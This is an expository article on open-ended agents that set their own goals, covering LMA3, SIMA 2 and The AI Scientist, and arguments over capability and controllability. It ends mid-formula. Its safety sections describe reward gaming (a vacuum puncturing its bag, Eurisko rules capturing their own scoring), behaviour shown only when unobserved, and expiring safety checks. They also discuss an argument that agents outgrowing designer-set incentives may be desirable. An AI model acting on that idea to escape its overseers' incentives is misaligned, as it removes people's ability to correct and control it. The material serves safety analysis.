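# Safety and human steerability of open-ended agents that set their own goals

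## How an agent sets its own goals in language

Most AI systems work on goals that somebody else has chosen, such as winning a game, answering a question or fetching a cup. A smaller line of research develops agents that set their own goals, practise them, and judge for themselves whether they have succeeded. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, proposed calling such agents autotelic, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end, goal). Children learn much of what they can do through projects that nobody assigned to them, and researchers in developmental robotics wanted machines to build skills the same way.

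In many recent systems, a language model writes the agent's goals as plain English sentences. This is attractive for anyone supervising the agent, because a person can read the goals, delete one or add another. Researchers disagree about how well that kind of steering works. They also disagree about whether high capability requires agents that set their own goals, whether these agents are unusually hard to control, whether a language model keeps their goals close to what people care about, and whether people should hand over goal-setting. Most of these arguments depend on the details of how the agents work.

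### One reward, many goals

Reinforcement learning is the method underneath most of this work. An agent observes the state of its world, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training changes the policy so that the total reward goes up. Later rewards usually count for less. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the agent tries to maximise, from step $t$ onward,

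$$\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

Designers specify everything they want from the agent in the function that computes $r$. An agent that gets a point for each sliced potato will learn to slice potatoes, and will learn about apples only by accident.

To have many skills, a single agent needs a goal-conditioned policy, which chooses each action from both the current state and a goal. The same agent in the same kitchen then reaches for the knife under one goal and for the fridge door under another. Colas and colleagues trace the idea to work by Kaelbling in 1993. Every goal needs its own reward function, so their survey defines a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact representation that the policy can take as input and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards the goal.

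The reward function $R_g$, the second half of that pair, is easy to overlook. If the goal is a point on a map, $R_g$ is simple arithmetic on distances. If the goal is "tidy up the kitchen", $R_g$ has to check the state of the kitchen and return a yes or a no. Until that check exists, the sentence is only a goal label. The label, what the policy does when it receives the label, and what the reward function accepts as success are three separate things.

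Untrained agents also fail at nearly every goal they attempt, so they rarely get a reward to learn from. The usual remedy is hindsight relabelling, best known from the "hindsight experience replay" method that Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2017. If an agent sets out to slice a potato but only manages to open a drawer and take out a knife, the failed episode is still a good demonstration of "pick up the knife". *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes how training, when it draws a stored step from memory, sometimes replaces the intended goal with one the agent actually achieved and recomputes the reward to match. These replacement goals are easy at first, because a random policy only achieves easy things by chance, and they move closer to the intended goals as the policy improves, which gives the agent a curriculum without anyone having to design it.

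The relabeler supplies the after-the-fact goal. This is trivial when goals are positions on a map, because the agent's final position is the achieved goal, but for goals in language the relabeler has to be able to describe what happened.

### Where the goals come from

In ordinary multi-goal training, engineers fix the set of goals and write the reward functions. An autotelic agent has its own goal generator. In the general algorithm from Colas and colleagues' survey, the agent observes its starting state, samples a goal, acts on it, stores what happened, relabels some of that experience, computes its own rewards and updates its policy. It then updates its goal representations, its reward function and its rule for sampling goals. Colas and colleagues count an agent as autotelic once it selects its own goals, even if engineers supplied everything else. Because of this minimal requirement,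 the word covers systems with very different degrees of goal autonomy (how much of the choice of goals people leave to the agent).

The agent still needs a meta-objective, a standing instruction or internal reward that determines which goals are worth generating. A popular one is learning progress. In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents learn to predict their competence on each goal and how fast it is improving, so that they can focus on goals where practice helps. In other systems the meta-objective is just a phrase in a prompt. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) gives the example "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment" and points out that even an instruction this vague constrains the goals the agent comes up with.

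Informally, an open-ended system has no fixed end state or final objective and keeps producing new things. The formal definition adds an observer, who must keep finding the outputs new while still being able to learn from them. No system is open-ended without limit, because its architecture and surroundings always constrain it. An autotelic agent, one that chooses its own goals, need not be open-ended. For example, an agent that always picks from the same 69 kitchen tasks is autotelic, but it will soon stop producing anything new.

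### One episode of LMA3

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) presents LMA3, an agent in which a language model handles most of the work involving goals. It uses gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early ChatGPT model, and people would build it somewhat differently today. But its parts are cleanly separated and its prompts are public, so it is a good example to study in detail.

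LMA3 acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. The agent issues a text command and receives a text description of the result. The game has 143 commands, about 30 to 50 of which are possible at any moment, and an episode lasts 25 steps. Every episode starts from the same state, and the same commands always have the same effects.

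The agent acts at random in its first episode. For the next 4,000 episodes, it draws goals uniformly from those it has already discovered, which keeps it on simple goals. The goal generator then switches on, and each episode runs as follows.

The generator is a call to the language model. The prompt contains a log of the previous episode, a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached, and an instruction to propose a sequence of two to four of those goals that would add up to "a new, interesting, or creative goal". The quoted phrase is the meta-objective. In one case the model proposed rearranging the yellow apple and the yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard, with four subgoals: pick up the apple, take the potato, place the potato in the cabinet, place the apple in the cupboard.

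The agent then attempts the goal, a step called the rollout. LMA3's policy is a dictionary that maps goal labels to sequences of commands, not a neural network. The agent plays the stored sequences for the subgoals one after another, and one time in five it breaks off the last sequence at a random point. It then issues random commands, favouring the ones it has rarely tried. It finds new things only by chaining old skills and by issuing these random commands at the end.

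Then the relabeler, another call to the same model, receives the log of the episode and returns up to ten descriptions of what the agent achieved, each with the step at which it happened. It does not use the goal that the agent was pursuing. Its prompt specifies the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative" achievements, so a version of the meta-objective enters the loop a second time, where people might not look for it.

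A third call serves as the reward function. It takes the log and a list of candidate goals (the main goal, the subgoals and everything the relabeler wrote) and returns yes or no for each goal. These answers give the agent its feedback and also provide a check on the relabeler, which can hallucinate. The check is limited because the same underlying model does both the relabeling and the checking.

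Finally, the agent stores each new goal description in a dictionary, along with the commands from the start of the episode to the step where the goal was completed. If the description is already there, the agent keeps only the shorter command sequence. The generator can then use new descriptions as subgoals, so a goal that was itself made of subgoals can become part of a later goal.

Under the storage rule, a short sequence that the reward function wrongly approves will displace a longer one that actually worked. A wrong step number can also end a stored sequence too early. One worked example in the relabeler's prompt places the cutting of a potato at step 84, but in the accompanying log the player picks up the potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85. A stored sequence that stopped at step 84 would leave the potato whole.

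### What LMA3 learned

An agent that chooses its own goals is hard to evaluate fairly. Colas and colleagues wrote 69 evaluation goals, mostly by combining the game's verbs with its objects (slice the red apple, open the dishwasher), and added the goal of preparing the recipe in the kitchen's cookbook. LMA3 had no access to this list. For comparison, they trained a baseline agent on these 69 goals, with hard-coded rewards and an "oracle" relabeler, code that detects without error when the agent has reached any of the 69.

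Most versions of LMA3 learned to reach a large fraction of the goals on the list during training. The best-known figure, a success rate of about 0.98 against 1.00 for the baseline, comes from an extra step after training. The researchers ran the oracle over the agent's memory, with no further time in the kitchen, and picked out the stored sequences that achieved each evaluation goal. The agent had therefore done nearly everything on the list at some point, but its own relabeler had often labeled the episode as something else. Because the 0.98 measures what was in memory, it overstates how reliably a person could have called up those skills by name. It also doesn't distinguish much between designs, since the stripped-down versions of LMA3 scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on the same test.

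Diversity separates them better. LMA3 produced about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes. These are distinct strings, and "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two. To get closer to kinds of activity, the researchers grouped goals by the stem of their first word and borrowed a family of measures from ecology called Hill numbers:

$$D^q = \Big(\sum_s p_s^{\,q}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}$$

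Here $p_s$ is the share of goals with stem $s$. Setting $q = 0$ counts the stems, while letting $q$ approach 1 gives the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which rare stems barely raise. LMA3 scored higher than its stripped-down versions on both measures. Its goals included "cook two red ingredients", "waste food", and tidying the room by returning the knife to its drawer. The generator's composite goals were less varied. They were all recipes of some kind, which the researchers attributed to the narrowness of the kitchen environment.

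The most useful result for steering comes from comparing two sets of 11 short examples in the relabeler's prompt. One set described simple acts, such as roasting a white onion, while the other contained more elaborate examples written by people, such as using the oven for the second time or finding out whether the key holder has something on it. The elaborate set produced a large and lasting rise in the diversity of goals, and more goals that combined several actions. It also produced slightly more goals that named categories ("a vegetable") instead of particular objects. Switching on the goal generator at episode 4,000 gave only a slight boost. This suggests that the relabeler, which described the agent's past, had more influence on the range of its goals than the goal generator, which proposed them.

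To check how reliable the rewards were, the researchers labelled 100 trajectories by hand and compared their labels with the model's. The reward function missed 9% of the 56 true successes (about five) and approved 9% of the 44 true failures (about four). With counts that small, the real error rates could easily be half or double. LMA3's scores on its own discovered goals come from the same reward function, so they include its mistakes.

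### Similar systems in 2025 and 2026

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) runs much the same loop with stronger models in a richer setting, 3D video games. One Gemini model sets tasks, an agent built on another Gemini model attempts them with keyboard and mouse, and a third rates video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. In ASKA, a Viking survival game the agent had not previously been trained on, it at first succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks and eventually succeeded at all of them. The same Gemini rater provided both the training signal and these scores. In a separate test, where people gave the agent instructions by hand, it got much further through the game than before.

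Physical robots choose from a much narrower set of goals. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot decide what to practise, but only from eight manipulation tasks that people wrote. A vision-language model identifies which tasks are possible in the current scene. The robot then samples among them with weight $\max(\epsilon, 1-\hat{p})$, where $\hat{p}$ is its recent success rate on the task and $\epsilon$ is a small minimum, so it more often practises the tasks it does badly. Human-judged success rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run of 456 episodes, people had to restore the scene 30 times.

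The most open-ended goal generation so far has come from general-purpose coding assistants. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for thirty hours each and gave them no task. Each had a body, text files for memory, and a short file describing it as curious and easily bored. They climbed hills, built towers, spelled out names in blocks and tried bowling. Afterwards they generally beat inexperienced agents on four measurable goals, such as building a tall tower within a time limit. The model's weights did not change, and what the agents had learned was stored in their notes.

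### Where a person can reach into the loop

All these systems leave openings for human influence, and LMA3's components are a convenient map of them.

The meta-objective is the broadest. *TerraLingua* (2026), an experiment with populations of language-model agents, uses three versions of it. One prompt tells agents that they have "no set goal" and may choose their own, another encourages them to innovate and make things, and the third contains no motivational text. Changing the meta-objective affects every later goal but gives only loose control, because a person who alters the phrase "interesting or creative" cannot know which particular goals will follow.

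Rewriting the generator's instructions is more direct. The SIMA Team note that changing the task setter's prompt changes the mix of tasks, and in ASKA they used this to focus practice on gathering, crafting, menus and building. The prompt can also set rules for the tasks. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026), every generated task must have a single explicit target, and once the agent succeeds more than 70% of the time, the generator must produce a new, considerably harder task.

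A person can also edit the list of goals itself. This is enough for the robot of Fang and colleagues, whose goals can only come from its library. It would be much less effective in LMA3. If someone deleted "waste food" from the dictionary, the relabeler could write the same label again the next time an episode ended with an apple in the bin. To remove the goal permanently, a person would have to change the relabeler as well as the list.

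The reward function determines what counts as achieving a goal. People can replace it with code, as in the oracle baseline, audit it against human labels, or tune it. The SIMA Team adjusted their scoring rubric until its results agreed with human preferences over a small set of trajectories. Changing the reward function keeps a goal's wording the same but changes which behavior satisfies it.

Memory also matters, increasingly so as agents come to store their skills in text. When Cloos and colleagues deleted the notes on one technique from their agents' files, performance dropped on the task that needed it. Deleting a false belief improved performance. Steering that seems to work can also fade if the agent doesn't save it to memory. When a user told Nachkov and colleagues' agent, built on the small Qwen3-4B model, to favour novel tasks, it adjusted its next tasks sensibly. But it didn't write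 the advice in its long-term file, and the effect soon wore off.

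## The case that open-ended learning is needed for high capability

The most ambitious reason for building agents that choose their own problems is that AI may not get far past human ability without them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the fullest case for this view in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence, meaning a system that performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, must be open-ended. If they are right, and if open-endedness requires agents to set their own goals, then letting only humans set goals could greatly limit what AI can do.

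### A definition that depends on the observer

Hughes and colleagues imagine an observer watching a system that produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3$ and so on. These could be aircraft designs, research papers or strategies for a game. Having seen the artifacts up to time $t$, the observer tries to predict a later one, $X_T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how badly the prediction misses, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness. The system is novel if

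$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, if the observer stops learning at time $t$, then beyond every later artifact there is another that is harder still to predict. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that seeing more of the history always makes a given later artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable.

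The simplest losses that satisfy both conditions are $\ell(t,T) = T - t$:

| Observer has seen artifacts up to | Loss on $X_2$ | Loss on $X_3$ | Loss on $X_4$ | Loss on $X_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t=1$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| $t=2$ | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $t=3$ | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| $t=4$ | – | – | – | 1 |

The losses rise along each row, which shows novelty, and fall down each column, which shows learnability. The next artifact always has a loss of 1, so the observer keeps learning but never catches up. Hughes and colleagues compare this to a student reading another lab's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder, but reading each paper makes the later ones easier to predict.

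Now suppose the system is a television showing random static. Every frame comes from the same distribution, so for an observer frozen at any $t$, all later frames are equally hard to predict. The losses might be $5 + 1/t$, which gives a first row of 6, 6, 6, 6 and a second row of 5.5, 5.5, 5.5. Static is learnable, because the columns still fall as the observer gradually learns its statistics, but it isn't novel, because the rows are flat. If someone keeps switching to channels with arbitrary new statistics, the television can keep surprising the observer. But the old channels don't help predict the next one, so the columns stop falling and the system is no longer learnable.

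A fixed dataset has the same problem as plain static. A model has learned its distribution, so an observer can too, and would then have nothing left to discover except chance variation. Hughes and colleagues conclude that language models trained on fixed datasets are not open-ended for any observer who can model the training data. They acknowledge that developers retrain their models on new data, including data from the models' own interactions, and that a model can combine ideas in its context window if something outside it checks the results. The conclusion therefore applies best to a frozen model sampled on its own, and less well to an agent that runs experiments and reads the results.

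Whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. A mouse learns nothing from a series of aircraft designs, an engineering student learns a lot, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace may find nothing new in them. AdA, a DeepMind agent that practises on 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, stops producing much novelty after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended.

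### From superhuman ability to self-chosen problems

The argument starts from the claim that a superhuman system must find solutions that are new to people. Training on human data can take a model only part of the way, because the data is finite and high-quality text may soon run out.

Hughes and colleagues accept that a sufficient dataset must be possible in principle, because if someone builds a superhuman system, the data used to train it will have been enough. But they argue that nobody could efficiently collect that data in advance. Making discoveries involves constantly adapting to new findings, and people seldom record that process neatly or completely. The system would have to generate the experience itself, much as scientists do when they propose a hypothesis, test it and build on the result.

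Something then has to decide which experiments to run. People could do it, but they may not know which problems lead to further progress. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue that people cannot yet imagine the series of problems leading from current machine learning to the most advanced AI, so algorithms should generate the series themselves.

The first step is the weakest. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, counts as open-ended because during training it kept producing strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. If its developers stop the training, it stops producing new strategies, but the final version still beats everyone. A large collection of frozen systems like this could outperform people at many tasks without producing anything increasingly new. Hughes and colleagues could reasonably answer that the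 relevant tasks include science and invention, which require finding new things. But that answer makes open-endedness part of what they mean by superhuman intelligence, so it is no longer a surprising requirement.

Learnability causes a separate difficulty, because a system whose discoveries no human could follow would not be open-ended for human observers, however capable it was. Hughes and colleagues accept that superhuman intelligence will interest people only to the extent that they can learn to understand it, and they rely on learnability to keep people informed. That is a reason to want superhuman systems to be open-ended, but it doesn't show that they all would be.

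### Stepping stones

A different reason to let algorithms find their own problems, from an older line of research, is that aiming directly at a difficult target can make it harder to reach. In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that the intermediate discoveries leading to an ambitious goal, which they call stepping stones, often look nothing like the goal, so a search that keeps only what resembles the target will discard them.

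In a maze, an agent rewarded for getting closer to the exit may get stuck in a dead end right beside it, because leaving the dead end means first moving further away. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search ignores the exit and selects agents by how much their behaviour differs from an archive of earlier behaviour. Some of these agents still reach the exit. The method worked on mazes designed to be deceptive in this way and on two-legged walking.

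Stanley's interest in stepping stones owes a lot to Picbreeder, a website described in Quanta Magazine (2019). Users saw 15 similar images and clicked on the one they found most interesting, and the site then filled the screen with variations on it. Stanley was using it when one picture turned into a race car. A similar pattern appeared in a later algorithm, the Innovation Engine, which had no human users. It evolved images for many categories at once and tested each new image in every category. Wang and colleagues report that good images in one category often evolved from images in seemingly unrelated categories, and that the search needed these intermediate steps.

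POET, whose authors include Stanley, Lehman and Jeff Clune, applies the idea to learning agents. The agents control a simulated two-legged walker on two-dimensional obstacle courses. POET creates new courses by making small changes to existing ones, and pairs each course with an agent. It keeps a new course if it looks challenging but likely to be solvable with further training. An earlier algorithm, minimal criterion coevolution, would delete any course that no current agent could solve. POET also periodically tries agents on each other's courses, and if another agent does better than the one paired with a course, its solution replaces the existing one.

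In experiments, POET produced and solved courses that the same optimiser could not solve from scratch. A curriculum that built up gradually to the same courses also failed. POET needed transfers between courses to succeed. This is good evidence for stepping stones, because the useful skill came from a different course and nobody had planned the route.

The hard courses in this comparison, however, were ones that POET had itself invented and solved, so POET was certain to have succeeded on every problem used to test the other methods. The result shows that direct training can miss solutions that exist, but not that POET could solve a challenge someone had chosen beforehand, which is usually what people want from a capable system.

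Hughes and colleagues expect POET's creativity to plateau once its agents can cross every terrain that its encoding can describe. However much the agents practised walking, they would not learn mathematics. *Enhanced POET* (2020), the follow-up, concedes that the original demonstration still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

### Clune's bet on learning everything

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, turned these ideas into a general strategy for building AI. In the usual approach, which he called manual, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and hope that someone will eventually combine them. His incomplete list has dozens of candidate blocks, while the notable attempts to combine such blocks had used around six to thirteen. He instead proposed an AI-generating algorithm that would learn the network architectures and the learning algorithms, and generate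 the training environments. He considered generating the environments the hardest and least studied part.

One of his arguments comes from the history of machine learning, where learned solutions have tended to replace designed ones. Computer vision researchers spent years writing feature detectors by hand, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features outperformed the handwritten ones. His other main argument is evolution, which began with simple replicators and produced the human mind without anybody choosing the problems organisms had to solve.

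Evolution proves that an open-ended process can produce general intelligence, but not that such a process is necessary, and it used an amount of computation that Clune calls unfathomable. Clune thought his route was more likely to get there first, but he was highly uncertain and said that the manual route might win. His position is therefore weaker than the claim in Hughes and colleagues' title, and easier to defend.

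### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Hughes and colleagues also predicted in 2024 that improvement from scaling models on passive data alone would "soon plateau". The rapid rise in AI capabilities since then doesn't refute this, because developers have also used a lot of reinforcement learning, much of it on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The forecast could be right even if developers have mostly supplemented passive data with problems set by people rather than with open-ended learning.

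Overall benchmark scores do not show how much each ingredient contributed. *SIMA 2*, the DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games, is a smaller case, but its developers describe its training in enough detail to distinguish the tasks humans set from those the agent set for itself.

Most of the agent's gameplay data came from people. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards, while others worked in pairs, one giving instructions and the other playing. For the main reinforcement learning stage, the developers put contractors into random game situations and asked them to suggest tasks that a player could complete from there. The developers also added tasks from recordings of human play. Two Gemini models without this game training succeeded on only 3.2% and 7.0% of the automatically scored tasks. The trained agent roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to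 experienced human players before it practised any tasks set by a model.

In one of the later self-improvement experiments, the agent eventually mastered a whole set of tasks in ASKA, but people had supplied the tasks. That result shows that an agent can learn from its own practice, but not whether agents should choose what to practise.

A second ASKA experiment does bear on that question, because its task-setting model used the agent's scores to concentrate on weaker skills. The agent had struggled with the game's unusual crafting menu but eventually learned to use it, and the final version could build a shelter within an hour of play. This is real evidence that a model can run a useful curriculum. But the developers compared the result with earlier agents that had never practiced in ASKA, not with one that had practiced the same amount on tasks chosen by people. The experiment therefore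 can't show how much of the gain came from the choice of tasks rather than from practice itself.

Automated research is closer to what Hughes and colleagues had in mind. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes research ideas, discards those too similar to published work, writes and runs the code for experiments, and drafts a paper about the results. The researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the researchers withdrew it as planned.

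The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The papers are a poor guide to what automated research can achieve now, because they date from early 2025 and today's models are much stronger. How people and the system divided the choices is more informative. People set the theme of the workshop, and the system was free to choose goals within it. People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, although they didn't edit the papers.

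The quality of The AI Scientist's papers, as rated by an automated reviewer, rose with the release date of the underlying language model and with the computing power spent on each paper. The system did not improve by accumulating discoveries. In the University of British Columbia's announcement *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune says further research could make possible a community of AI agents that build on their own earlier findings. The AI Scientist was not yet running such a process, which would be open-ended in the full sense.

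Clune also co-authored POET, *SIMA 2* and the AI Scientist paper. The evidence for the view comes from a fairly small circle of researchers, and it would be more convincing if groups not committed to the view had found the same things, though this is no reason to doubt the individual results.

### Open-ended systems whose goals people choose

Even if every superhuman system must be open-ended, it doesn't follow that an agent must choose its own goals. Open-endedness is a property of a sequence of outputs as an observer sees them. Goal autonomy concerns who decides what to work on. The systems in this debate divide that work in very different ways:

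| System | What people decided | What the software generated |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | The rules of Go and the aim of winning | Its own opponents and practice games |
| Picbreeder | Which image to develop at each step | Variations on that image |
| POET | The kinds of obstacle and the job of crossing them | Particular courses and transfers between them |
| *SIMA 2* in ASKA, second experiment | The game and the skills to concentrate on | Individual practice tasks |
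| The AI Scientist | The research area and which outputs to take forward | Ideas, experiments and papers |

AlphaGo is the clearest counterexample to the claim that open-ended systems must set their own goals. Hughes and colleagues use it as a model case of an open-ended system, yet it had one goal throughout training, and people chose that goal. They acknowledge that AlphaGo is too narrow to discover new science and that its fixed rules made the search manageable. A defender of self-chosen goals could reasonably argue that a general system would have no such rules to rely on. But Picbreeder had no overall objective, and people still made every selection. Hughes and colleagues also suggest having people help drive open-ended systems, and they present agents that set their own goals as an extension of reinforcement learning, one of several possible paths.

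The best remaining argument for self-chosen goals is practical. Nobody could pick by hand from AdA's 25 billion task variants, and an automated laboratory would slow to human speed if a person had to approve every experiment. This argument strongly supports letting software choose practice tasks and intermediate steps, but gives much less support to letting it choose the overall aims, because people need to set those far less often and doing so causes little delay.

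The stepping-stone argument casts some doubt on that division, since a person who sets the goal may also rule out the detour that would have led to it. How often this happens outside mazes and obstacle courses is an empirical question. Researchers could test it directly by training copies of the same agent for the same amount of time, some on problems chosen by people and others on problems chosen by a model, then comparing them on tasks that neither the people nor the model chose.

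## The case that open-ended agents are unusually hard to control

A system that keeps producing new things will sometimes produce things its designers did not want. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that this poses safety problems beyond the ones AI safety researchers usually study. Clune and Lehman had both worked on POET and wanted open-ended AI to succeed.

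They contrast open-ended search with directed search, which is how most machine learning works. In directed search, engineers write a score for the result they want and train a system to raise it. In open-ended search, they set up conditions and hope something good will emerge.

### Three levels of incentive

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between the ideal objective, which is what the designer hopes for (including that nobody gets hurt), and the explicit incentives, which are what the algorithm rewards. They add that if the search produces agents that can learn, those agents develop incentives of their own, which may match neither.

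| | Ideal objective | Explicit incentive | Agent's own incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Correct labels | Accuracy on examples | None to speak of |
| Evolution, treated as a search for intelligence | Intelligent beings | Survive and reproduce | Hunger, sexual desire and other drives |
| LMA3, the kitchen agent | A wide range of skills | Goals a language model finds new, interesting or creative | Hardly any, since it only replays stored commands and tries random ones |

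A classifier is trained to be accurate, which is close to what its engineers want. A designer who hopes to produce intelligence might instead use an objective like "survive and reproduce," which doesn't mention intelligence and is at best a guess about what kind of pressure might eventually lead to it. The designer then controls the results only indirectly. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to regulating an economy or allocating research funds.

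Directed search also has gaps between the levels. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. The engineers in that case were at least trying to describe the outcome they wanted, whereas in open-ended search the gap is part of the method. LMA3's goal of wasting food fitted a prompt that asked for interesting achievements, but few people would want a kitchen agent to practise it.

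The gap between the explicit incentive and the agent's own incentives can also widen if its environment later changes. Hunger kept our ancestors fed, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

The designer's control is much more indirect in some open-ended systems than in others. The SIMA 2 developers told their task setter to concentrate on crafting and menus, which is close to directed search. An instruction such as "maximize your long-term creative impact" leaves nearly everything up to the agent.

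It is unclear whether people could predict the results of an open-ended search. Small changes in the starting conditions can have large effects much later, but many different runs may still end up similar at a higher level. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if someone reran the history of life, human-level intelligence would probably not appear again. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the biological evidence on this as mixed.

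### Escaping evolution's incentive

Suppose evolution had been someone's project to produce beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive, to survive and reproduce, encoded nothing about that aim, yet the project succeeded at least in producing intelligence. The intelligent beings then stopped following the incentive. People use birth control, and they question their own desires using reasoning that originally helped their ancestors survive.

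Ecoffet and colleagues think this was good. They believe nearly everything of moral worth, including love, justice and creativity, depends on humans having gone beyond what evolution rewarded. A society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction would eliminate most of it as inefficient.

This fits poorly with the usual approach to AI safety, which tries to match an AI's aims closely to an objective that people have specified. That approach draws on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of ability can go with any goal, so a very capable system with a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, could do enormous damage. But if the explicit incentive is only a crude stand-in, like "be novel", then an agent that sticks to it faithfully is also a bad result, and designers might prefer one that outgrows it.

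People judge their escape from the incentive to reproduce by the values they ended up with. A designer who had wanted maximum reproduction would see humanity as a serious failure of control, and the designers of open-ended AI would be in the same position. An agent that outgrew its incentives might be pleased with the outcome even if the people around it were not.

This problem may be avoidable if moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, is correct. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that search may then be more likely to produce agents that reason their way to the same moral judgements as people. Philosophers dispute moral realism, though, and an agent could recognise a moral truth without caring about it. Evolution is also a single case, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

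### Foxes and cane toads

People have tried to steer evolution many times, with mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and researchers produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Ecoffet and colleagues take this as evidence that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process after the fact. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological harm without reducing the problem they were meant to solve.

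The fox breeders examined every generation and chose the parents of the next, while the people who released the toads changed an ecosystem once and then had no control over what happened. These examples suggest that control depends heavily on being able to select at each round and keep the population contained. Someone overseeing an agent is roughly in the breeders' position if they approve each new goal before the agent can practise it, but closer to the position of those who released the toads if they write a broad meta-objective and leave the agent running on the open internet.

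Breeders could also easily see which animals were tame. Selection would work much less well on a trait that animals showed only when nobody was watching.

Selecting at every round takes a lot of human attention, and control at this level starts to compete with creativity. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, so they might publish the design of a weapon along the way. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, which would probably slow progress. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to know the right balance between control and creativity, or whether a satisfactory one exists, and they say they have few confident recommendations.

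### Why a safety check might expire

Most of that argument predates agents built on large language models. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) update it for these agents in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness and argue that the novelty it requires makes open-ended systems inherently unpredictable.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, also argues that as an agent builds up a library of tools, the number of ways it can combine them grows exponentially. Twenty tools have about a million possible subsets and 40 have about a trillion, so nobody can test them all. Engineers never test ordinary software exhaustively either, but it mostly stays the same between releases, whereas an agent that is still learning can change the day after a test.

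Guidance can also go out of date. A list of forbidden commands isn't much use once the agent can write its own scripts. Automatic judges have the same problem. Cao and Yang (2026) point out in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that a fixed evaluator cannot score things it was never designed to represent, so a system that invents new concepts also needs new ways of evaluating them. Letting the system write its own standards carries a different risk. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, could revise its own rules of thumb, including those for deciding what was worth pursuing, and some of the rules gained control of the criterion used to score them.

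For now this is mostly a worry about future systems. Cao and Yang know of no current system that clearly both invents lasting new concepts across domains and revises its own standards for judging them. In POET and similar systems, designers still largely specify what counts as novel, solvable or interesting, so people keep fairly strong control.

Sheth and colleagues also worry that an agent that passes an alignment test today may not pass it next month, because its objectives and behaviour have changed. Components that each behave well may still interact badly. When something goes wrong, investigators may struggle to find the cause, since a small early difference can change the course of the whole run. Many tests of AI systems involve changing one thing and comparing the results, which is of little help if every change alters everything that follows.

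The traceability problem looks worst for agents in the outside world, because developers cannot recreate the conditions the agent encountered, such as the internet as it was on a given day. In a simulation, they can save the random seeds and intermediate states and replay a run exactly, although the replay doesn't explain why events happened as they did.

### The condition for failed certification

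Sheth and colleagues give a formal version of the idea that a safety check can expire. Let $A_{t'}$ be the artifact that the system produces at time $t'$, and let $h(A_{t'})$ be the harm it does. Let $M_t$ stand for what an observer has learned from the system's outputs up to time $t$. The observer's estimate of the risk is then

$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[\,h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t\,]$$

An artifact is acceptably safe if this estimate is no higher than some limit $\epsilon$. Certification fails if

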